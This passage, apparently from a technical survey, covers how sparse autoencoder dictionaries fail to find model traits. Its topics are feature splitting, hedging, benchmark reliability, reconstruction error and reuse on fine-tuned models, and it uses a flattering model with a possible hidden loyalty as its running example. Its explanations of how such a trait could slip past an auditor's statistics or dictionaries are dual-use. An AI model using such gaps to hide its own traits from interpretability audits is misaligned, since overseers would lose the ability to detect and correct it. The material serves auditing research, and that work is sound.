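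### Meaningful and arbitrary splits

Splitting praise by the kind of work would do as little harm as the split between capital and lowercase L, provided the auditor sees all the parts. A split does more harm when its basis is unrelated to the property. If one latent fired on praise in replies that open with a greeting and another on praise in replies that don't, their labels might mention greetings and leave out praise.

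Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this kind of split feature sharding. Two latents have nearly the same decoder direction, so they add nearly the same thing to the reconstruction, but their encoders make them fire in different contexts. In a dictionary with about 65,000 latents for the small model Pythia 160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but on the same token only 7 times. The cosine similarity was 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions.

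Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was firing. Each addition made the word "aim" more likely in at least 15 of 18 prompts, and their overall effects on the output were nearly parallel. So the two latents affect the model in much the same way, although an auditor who read only the texts on which they fire would give them different labels. A linguist might find the distinction between articles and possessives meaningful, so a split can look sensible from the examples even when it doesn't reflect a difference in what the latents do.

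The pattern also appears beyond this single worked case. On average across dictionaries, 21.5% of pairs of latents with similar decoder directions fired in largely separate places. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 dictionaries and found that near-duplicate directions were most common among the latents that account for the largest share of total activation. An auditor who ranks latents by strength will read these first.

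### Whether any width gives basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any one dictionary width divides a model into canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that don't break down further. If one did, auditors could use that width and treat other divisions as mistakes. The researchers trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

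To test completeness, they added single latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the added latent carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counts it twice, so the new latent should replace an old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by decoder direction. For GPT-2, they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

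Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size. One of the 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it fires, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary therefore fails to capture something in those texts, rather than representing it with a broader latent.

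Wider dictionaries miss less, but their latents aren't the simplest units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first, to test whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of small dictionaries trained directly on the model. But the second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are partial.

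Wide dictionaries learn latents for combinations of features because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two fire for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so only one fires. The same could happen with flattery. If praise occurs with four kinds of work, and with either a confident or a nervous user, a wide dictionary could have eight latents for flattery.

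Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose, and advise trying several. They studied two small models and no dictionaries with millions of latents, so they can't rule out different results at much larger scales.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Even at a fixed width, the division into latents depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

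For Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 latents were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Adding more dictionaries only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many latents that appeared in only one dictionary could be labelled accurately, so the unshared latents aren't all noise, although latents that appeared in more dictionaries had better labels on average. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well. The closest latent in the other dictionary fired on fragments inside longer words.

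Agreement fell as dictionaries grew wider and as more latents were allowed to fire, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries with a penalty on latent strength agreed more than TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of small dictionaries with that penalty had found more than 90% of latents shared. So the 30% figure depends on how the dictionaries are built and trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that dictionaries can function alike without reproducing the same features.

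Paulo and Belrose didn't look at traits. A latent found in only one dictionary also doesn't mean that the other has lost the information, since the other may divide it differently. But two auditors who study the same flattering model with dictionaries that differ only in their seed could reasonably report different lists. If only one finds a latent for praising business plans, they don't necessarily disagree about the model.

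### A trait lost in a ranking

Splitting can hide a trait completely when the auditor ranks latents by how often they fire. Suppose the auditor collects 200 replies from the flattering model and 200 control replies from an ordinary assistant, and counts the replies on which each latent fires. A general praise latent fires on 80 of the flattering replies and 10 of the controls. To judge whether the difference could be chance, the auditor computes

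$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}}$$

where $p_1 = 0.40$ and $p_2 = 0.05$ are the two firing rates and $\bar{p} = 0.225$ is the rate over all 400 replies. This gives a z of about 8.4.

The dictionary has 65,536 latents, so thousands of them would pass an ordinary 5% test by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of latents, which raises the threshold to a z-score of about 4.9. The praise latent is well above that. The table shows what happens if the replies it fires on are instead divided equally among several latents, with no overlap.

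| Latents that share the praise | Flattering replies on which each fires | Control replies on which each fires | z for each | Clears 4.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 8.4 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 16 | 2 | 3.4 | No |
| 8 | 10 | about 1 | 2.8 | No |

z falls roughly with the square root of the number of parts. The model flatters people exactly as much in the last row as in the first, but no latent in the last row can be distinguished from those that score high by chance. The normal approximation behind z is rough for such small counts, but an exact test leads to the same conclusion. Even a latent that fired on 11 flattering replies and no controls would have a p-value of about 0.0008, roughly a thousand times too high to pass.

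More data would help, but with the same firing rates the auditor would need about 650 replies of each kind. Grouping the latents helps without more data. If the auditor counts the replies on which any of the eight latents fires, z goes back above 8. But the auditor has to choose the group before looking at the counts, because picking the eight latents that differ most would produce a large difference even from pure noise. The auditor can instead group latents with similar decoder directions, which the parts of a split feature should have if each part still contains the general direction.

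The loss comes from comparing firing rates across replies. Selecting the most strongly firing latents at each token, as AuditBench does, is less prone to this loss, because the narrow latent may fire as strongly on a business plan as a general one would.

Uneven splits cause a different error, in which the auditor reports only part of the trait. Suppose the latent for praising business plans fires on 35 flattering replies and 3 controls, and seven other latents divide the remaining 45 flattering replies. The first has a z of about 5.5 and passes, while the others, with six or seven replies each, fail. The first latent's label is accurate, so the auditor correctly reports that the model flatters people about their business plans. But a developer who fixed only that would leave more than half of the flattering replies unchanged. The auditor could catch the mistake by showing the assistant a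 bad poem, but would have no reason to try that based on the label.

The numbers in this example are invented, and it isn't known how many latents a trait typically occupies. For first letters, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found an average of three latents per letter in a standard dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 40 (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). A split into three equal parts would already lower the example's z to about 4.4, below the threshold.

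### When the dictionary is too small

A smaller dictionary would avoid much of this splitting, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents for all the features mixes correlated features together. The paper calls this hedging because the dictionary represents two features imperfectly instead of one feature well.

The smallest case has one latent and two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, with perpendicular directions of length 1. The second feature appears only when the first does. Let $P_1$ be the probability that $f_1$ appears alone and $P_{12}$ the probability that both appear. Suppose the latent uses one direction for both encoding and decoding, at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$. Leaving out bias terms, the expected reconstruction error is

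$$E(\theta) = P_1 \sin^2\theta + P_{12}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent matches $f_1$ exactly, and the error is $P_{12}$. Turning the latent slightly towards $f_2$ costs almost nothing when $f_1$ is alone, because $\sin^2\theta$ is tiny for small angles, but it helps at once when both are present. The error is lowest where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2P_{12}}{P_1}$$

This angle is above zero if the two features ever occur together. In one experiment, $f_1$ appeared alone 20% of the time ($P_1 = 0.20$) and with $f_2$ 5% of the time ($P_{12} = 0.05$). The formula predicts a latent with 0.24 times as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, and the trained latent had about a quarter as much. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because the latent fires equally often whether or not $f_2$ is mixed in.

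Hedging still occurred at a low penalty when the two features were positively correlated but not strictly nested, though a high enough penalty could prevent it. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature.

In the flattering model, let $f_1$ be a courteous customer-service manner and $f_2$ be praise. If three quarters of the courteous replies also contain praise, the best single latent is about 40 degrees from $f_1$, almost halfway between the two. Its examples would all be courteous and most would contain praise, so a label such as "polite customer service" would fit every one. Ordinary assistants are polite too, so the latent would fire often on the control replies and the auditor would see little difference between the models. Steering would also mislead the auditor, because strengthening this latent would increase both courtesy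 and praise.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old latents had included parts of other features, those parts should shift to the new latents. So they measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

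Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as width increased to 65,536, the largest tested, but never reached zero. When one latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192, it came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most had been firing on the HTML attribute "rel", which mainly appears in such links. One would expect a latent like that to have carried the missing feature.

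### Nested dictionaries and their costs

A Matryoshka dictionary tries to keep general latents while adding specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest made up of the first 2,048, and required every group to reconstruct the activations without help from the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The loss has no sparsity penalty because they controlled sparsity by limiting how many latents could fire. If the first 2,048 latents included one for praise, it would also have to fire on poems, because the smallest group must reconstruct the input without a poetry latent that comes later.

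On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, these dictionaries needed an average of one latent per first letter, compared with three for the standard design. Their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49. They explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train, but this looks like a good trade for an auditor.

The first group is in effect a very small dictionary, so its latents tend to mix correlated features, a problem called hedging. Absorption gives a general latent's encoder a negative amount of the specific feature, while hedging gives it a positive amount. *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the groups differently so that the two can cancel. In an artificial example with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner group a quarter of the outer group's weight made the dictionary nearly perfect. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each group 0.75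 times the weight of the next larger one did best on several measures. But the right balance depends on how often each pair of features occurs together, so no single weight can balance both effects for every latent, and a general praise latent could still mix in courtesy.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) addresses the disagreement between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling train a Matryoshka dictionary, score its most general latents by how much each contributes to the model's next-token prediction, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total contribution. They then fix the encoder directions of those latents, reset everything else to random values, and train again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had persisted, and new dictionaries at other sparsity levels can reuse them.

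A stable core would let auditors reuse labels and compare results, but it might not include the traits they are looking for. The score for a latent is a high percentile of its contribution across tokens, such as the 99th. With the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens would score zero, however much it matters when it fires. The core could therefore include flattery that appears in every reply, but probably not a hidden loyalty that appears only when one country comes up.

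### How far to trust the reported improvements

Most claims that one design beats another rest on SAEBench, so they depend on its scores being reliable. Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, tested six of its evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds and tracked scores during training, when a dictionary should improve. Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that each dictionary's true quality could be computed.

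Two evaluations did badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on data where two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender, and measures how well removing latents takes away the unwanted one. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes are unaffected. At some settings, both scores fell during training, which would mean that an untrained dictionary is better. Spurious correlation removal also ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it removed 500 latents, its scores correlated negatively with how closely the dictionaries matched the true features. Targeted probe perturbation scores, at the usual setting, hardly correlated with that match at all. Chanin recommends against using either evaluation.

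The most reliable evaluation was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Its scores barely changed between seeds, and it separated very different designs, but it was less reliable at separating variants of the same design. Chanin trained four kinds of Matryoshka dictionary three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores, four of which measured reconstruction, showed differences between the variants that could be confidently distinguished from chance. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

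This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, since Bussmann and colleagues cite large gains on the two discredited evaluations. They also report gains in sparse probing, which fared better. The absorption and splitting results are harder to judge, because Chanin left those measures out on the grounds that they diagnose particular faults and not overall quality. Absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, far more than the seed noise seen in the better evaluations could explain, so the reduction is probably real for first letters. Small gains from reweighting the groups or fixing a core deserve much less confidence, especially where they come from a single score.

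None of these evaluations tests a model trait. A dictionary that represents "starts with L" with one latent might still split flattery across many, because flattery is less sharply defined than a first letter and overlaps with encouragement and good manners.

### Choosing a width and an L0

An auditor who can get dictionaries of several widths should use them together. A small dictionary can show that something broad has changed, and a larger one can help separate it from whatever the small one merged it with. If a courteous-service latent in the small dictionary corresponds to a dozen praise latents in the large one, the auditor has found a likely trait that neither dictionary shows clearly. The auditor can find these correspondences without relying on labels by matching decoder directions between the widths, as Leask and colleagues did.

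Very low and very high L0 values also cause problems, as the first-letter experiments showed. *Feature Hedging* found somewhat more hedging at very low L0 in one common design. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect L0 makes a dictionary learn incorrect features. This could happen because, if an activation contains 60 features and only 30 latents may fire, some latents have to represent several features at once. First-letter latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the later ones. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, and there is little reason to expect the same values to work best for flattery.

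## Reconstruction error: what the dictionary leaves out

Choosing a better width or L0 makes a dictionary's reconstructions more accurate, but they still differ from the activations by an error vector, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$. Researchers often call this unlabelled remainder dark matter.

The usual measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}$$

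The denominator is the error from reconstructing every token's activation as the average activation. A dictionary with an FVU of 0.1 makes a tenth of that error, so it explains 90% of the variance. It can still miss more than 10% of the model's features, and any given feature could be among them.

### Room for a trait in the missing tenth

Suppose the activations of the flattering model have a total variance of 100, and praise has its own direction with a variance of 1. A dictionary reconstructs everything at right angles to that direction with a squared error of 9. Along the praise direction it outputs the average value for every token, which adds an error of 1. Its FVU is (9 + 1)/100, so it explains 90% of the variance, but its output carries no information about praise. Another dictionary could have the same FVU by capturing praise perfectly and making an error of 10 elsewhere. In general,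 the FVU shows that a dictionary hasn't omitted a given direction only if that direction's share of the variance is larger than the FVU.

One percent of the variance is large for a single direction. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so the average direction holds about 0.04% of the variance, and the missing tenth could hold about 230 such directions.

Rare features have small shares even if they are strong when they occur. A feature that appears with strength $s$ on a fraction $q$ of tokens has a variance of $q(1-q)s^2$. With a strength of 5 and the same total variance of 100, the shares are:

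| Tokens on which the feature appears | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | 2.25% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% |

A latent that captured the feature in the third row perfectly would lower the FVU by only a quarter of a percentage point. Learning it therefore does little to reduce the training error, and someone comparing two dictionaries by FVU would hardly notice if it were missing. If there is room for only one more latent, a feature present on 0.1% of tokens has to be about ten times as strong as one present on 10% to reduce the error equally.

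The variance also falls to zero if a feature is present on every token at the same strength. The decoder's constant term can then reconstruct the feature correctly without any latent firing for it. An auditor who trained a dictionary only on the flattering assistant's replies could therefore miss a perfectly uniform tone of praise.

### What the error consists of

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is predictable, so an auditor can't dismiss it as random noise. They used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They fitted linear predictions on 150,000 of these, tested them on the rest, and scored each prediction by its R², the share of the variance it accounts for.

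They first predicted the error's squared length with a linear function of the activation, which gave an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Except in the first few layers, this function predicted it much better than the token's identity, the number of active latents or the activation's length did.

This would be expected if the error consisted largely of features the dictionary hadn't learned. Suppose the missing features have perpendicular unit directions $y_i$, and each is absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The error's squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. The dot product of the activation with the single vector $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ equals the same sum if the rest of the activation is perpendicular to these features. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less exact.

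They then predicted the error vector itself. The R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. So a dictionary mostly fails to reconstruct some directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. If the prediction were just correcting for reconstructions that are too short, the two would have pointed the same way.

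Engels and colleagues summarize this result by saying that about half of the error vector is predictable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that their score is an average over the vector's coordinates. Coordinates with little variance count as much as those with a lot, so the score can differ from the predictable share of the total error.

The vector prediction gives a way of dividing the error into linear error, which the prediction accounts for, and nonlinear error, which it doesn't. Engels and colleagues measured how each changes with width. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the nonlinear part was about the same size in dictionaries of very different widths, and all the improvement came from the linear part. They inferred that the improvement consists of newly learned features, which leads to a three-way division:

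| Part of the error | How they identified it | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | The linear error that disappears as width grows | Shrinks |
| Remaining linear error | The linear error that the fitted trend leaves even at very large widths | Stays |
| Nonlinear error | Whatever a linear function of the activation can't predict | Stays about the same at a fixed L0 |

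For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the survey's fitted curve is $\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$, where $w$ is the width. On this curve, the unexplained share falls from 31% at about 16,000 latents to 22% at 1 million, and extrapolation suggests that no width would bring it below about 19%. At other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat with width, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

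Wider dictionaries also do badly on the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues compared pairs of dictionaries with an L0 of about 60. Multiplying the narrower one's error on each token by a single constant predicted the wider one's error well, though less well when the widths were far apart. So if a dictionary reconstructs a passage in the flattering model's replies poorly, an auditor shouldn't expect a wider one to fix it.

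### Missing features or mistakes by the dictionary

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in ways that matter for finding traits. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part. The dictionary for the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points easier to label. The researchers suggest that the linear part contains the missing features, along with dense activity that no small set of directions can describe, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of the original dictionary's own mistakes, such as misestimating a feature's strength.

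To test this on activations with known components, they used a dictionary's own reconstructions as the activations. They removed some latents to simulate missing features and added noise either to the activations, to simulate dense activity, or to the output, to simulate the dictionary's errors. Their estimates of the two components correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise they had added. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on some structure in real features that nobody has identified.

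If their explanation is right, a missed trait is more likely to be in the linear part, and some of it may be recoverable. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. The specialized dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. Apparently the general dictionaries missed linear features that a dictionary could have learned. An auditor might likewise find more of a flattery trait with a dictionary trained on feedback conversations, although the paper studied medical language, not traits.

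Better encoding helped less. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions but used a slower search to choose the latents for each activation, which reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Reconstructions from the preceding layer's components predicted at most about 10% of the total error.

### Good reconstruction with few true features

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation well and still use the wrong directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simple case where all activations lie along one direction $v$. Infinitely many TopK dictionaries reconstruct these activations with zero error, and two of them can use almost unrelated directions.

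The construction uses pairs of latents that cancel each other's mistakes. Let $u$ be a direction perpendicular to $v$, and let two latents have the directions

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

If both latents fire equally, their $u$ parts cancel and only $v$ remains. At an angle of 80 degrees, each latent has a cosine similarity of just 0.17 to $v$, and both must fire at 2.88 to reconstruct $v$ at strength 1. Switching one off leaves a squared error of about 8.3, whereas deleting $v$ would leave an error of 1. An auditor who ablated either latent to understand it would mostly see the effects of $u$, which was never in the data. A penalty on latent strength would discourage this arrangement, but TopK dictionaries don't have one.

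The proof shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested what training finds. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features with random directions, about 20 of them present at a time. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some decoder direction was close enough to it, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

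When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of firing latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token, found 3 of the 3,200. Only ordinary TopK did well, recovering 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on every token leaves less room for alternative solutions.

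Real features differ widely in how often they occur, so in a second version the most common feature appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If each design had recovered every feature above some frequency and none below it, the cutoff would be about 1 in 1,100 activations for TopK and 1 in 35 for the other three.

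These cutoffs don't carry over to real dictionaries, which are much wider and have latents for single words such as "short". The artificial data was also crowded, with 20 features in 100 dimensions, and the features occurred independently. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with more realistic correlations. Again, TopK came closest to the true features, while the others explained much of the variance (77% to 84% at the lower of two sparsity settings) but matched the features poorly. The variance calculation also shows that the loss itself favours common features, so real dictionaries probably have this bias too, whatever its size.

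### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different test for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They trained dictionaries on these models with one part frozen at, or kept close to, its random starting values, and measured how much worse these did than fully trained dictionaries. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder directions. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting points at 0.8 or higher.

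The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that can use only one latent, and guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
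|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing score | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary's latents were also nearly as easy to label as the trained dictionary's, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't be used to establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of sparse dictionaries in general.

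The claim that random baselines "match" trained dictionaries is too strong, though. The frozen decoder comes closest in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in editing, so no single baseline matches trained dictionaries on everything. Across models, layers and designs, trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison had only three training runs per version, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

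The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its latents can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point that training favours. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31. This tighter limit lowered the variance explained to 0.69, but the probing accuracy only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

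Chanin found that two single runs of the one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable, at least on the Gemma Scope dictionary used for that check. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, so the test would have trouble telling the two dictionaries apart even if one were better. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that tested whether changing a few latents could control a specific computation in the model. A dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse on that test. A test tied to a particular behaviour may therefore detect learning that the general measures miss.

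TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions came roughly as close to the trained version as those of the other designs did. TopK's near-perfect score in the simplest artificial case is therefore not a reason for an auditor to trust a TopK dictionary.

### How much behaviour passes through the error

A feature missing from the dictionary matters to an auditor mainly if the model uses it. Researchers can test this by replacing each activation with its reconstruction and seeing how the model's output changes. They usually measure the change in cross-entropy loss, which rises when the model predicts the next token less well. Engels and colleagues made this replacement, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so even the part of the error that may come from the dictionary's own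 mistakes affects the output.

Some early results suggested that reconstruction errors were unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues cite a finding by Gurnee that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. In follow-up work by others, the difference disappeared when the errors were compared with changes along the direction between two real activations. The errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes.

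In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how the small model Pythia 70M chooses between verb forms such as "do" and "does" after phrases like "the athlete that the managers like". They treated the latents and the error vectors as separate parts of the computation and removed parts by fixing them at their average values. The errors held only 1% to 15% of the variance, but removing them from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model. Removing them from the outputs of the attention and MLP components, the two kinds of processing unit inside a layer, did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same with a different method for tracing the computation.

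In another test, Marks and colleagues left all the errors in place but switched off a few important latents, and the model could no longer choose the right verb form. The errors were therefore necessary for this task but not sufficient. When they did remove errors, they removed them at many layers at once, so the error at the single layer an auditor reads probably matters less.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes another study, in which Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of a model's computation runs through the errors. They replaced parts of an 18-layer model with 10 million latents that could act across layers, then traced the paths from input to output, weighted by strength. About 39% of the total influence ran through error terms. This percentage isn't comparable with an FVU, because it is a share of influence along paths, not of variance.

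Several results confirm that variance is a poor guide to behaviour:

- The survey describes an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on directions for concepts. They isolated a component that held only 6% to 7% of the variance of these directions and swapped it for another concept's. The other concept then appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. They didn't test whether a dictionary's reconstruction keeps the small component.
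- In a study by Braun and colleagues, also described there, the direction with the most variance at one point in a model had no effect on its output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary nevertheless devoted 593 latents to it.
- *ReSAE* (2026) tested a new design on Pythia 1.4B that explained less variance than the usual one at every sparsity level. It still preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced four layers, each computed from the original activations. At its best the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.
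- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six dictionaries at one point in Gemma 3 1B. FVU had almost no correlation, between −0.11 and 0.03, with two measures of how badly the latents' separate effects predicted their combined effect on behaviour.

A small rise in loss doesn't show that rare behaviour has been preserved either. Suppose a trait affects 1 token in 1,000 and the reconstruction removes it, raising the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss then rises by 0.003, which is small compared with the 0.138 rise over the unmodified model in even the best *ReSAE* result. An auditor who already suspects a trait can run the model on reconstructions and check its output for that trait.

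### Whether traits can be in the error

The closest evidence we have for a trait comes from work on refusal. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, report that controlling the latents associated with refusal did not fully control the behaviour, and that it could change back mainly through the reconstruction error. They deliberately searched for such changes, so the result shows that the error can carry a behaviour like refusal, but not that it normally does.

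*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) took directions that steer a model towards seven behaviours, including sycophancy, and passed them through a dictionary's encoder. All seven produced nearly the same leading latents as a vector of zeros. The directions had lengths outside the range of normal activations, so the encoder's constant terms largely determined which latents fired. This is a reason to avoid using the encoder in this way, but it is not direct evidence that dictionaries miss traits, because the experiment did not test whether the same dictionary would register sycophancy in the activations of a model that is being sycophantic.

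None of these experiments trained a trait into a model and then found it in the error, so it remains a conjecture that traits can end up there. The variance calculation, the bias towards common features and the importance of the error for grammar all support it. It is more plausible for some traits than for others. A hidden loyalty that surfaces only when one country comes up would account for a tiny share of the variance in general text, so a dictionary trained on such text would gain little by giving it a latent. The dictionary would gain more from a latent for flattery that appears in most replies, especially if the praise is strong and varies in strength.

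Researchers could directly test whether a dictionary leaves out flattery by training separate probes for it on a model organism's activations, their reconstructions and the reconstruction errors. If the probes detected flattery in the activations and the errors but not in the reconstructions, the dictionary would have left it out. Removing the flattery direction from the errors would then show whether the model uses that direction.

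## Traits learned after the dictionary was trained

A dictionary that reconstructs the original model's activations well may still have no latent for a trait the model learns later. An auditor with access to both versions of the model can reuse the old dictionary, train a new one on the fine-tuned model, or train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both. All three approaches can miss a new trait or attach it to the wrong latent.

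### Reusing the old dictionary

Reusing an old dictionary takes the least work, and Sheshadri and colleagues did this in AuditBench. Old dictionaries usually still work after a model changes. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kissane and colleagues in which dictionaries largely transferred from base models to their fine-tuned versions. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by setting half of their main weights to zero. On the pruned models, the original dictionaries did only slightly worse than dictionaries trained on those models.

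But pruning doesn't teach a model anything, and a good overall reconstruction doesn't show that an old dictionary has captured a narrow new trait.

Suppose fine-tuning gives the flattering model a new direction $t$, of length 1, which is active at strength 2 when the model flatters someone. The closest latent in the old dictionary tracks polite customer service, and its direction $p$ has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to $t$. The new activity then splits into two parts:

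$$2t = 1.00\,p + 1.73\,u$$

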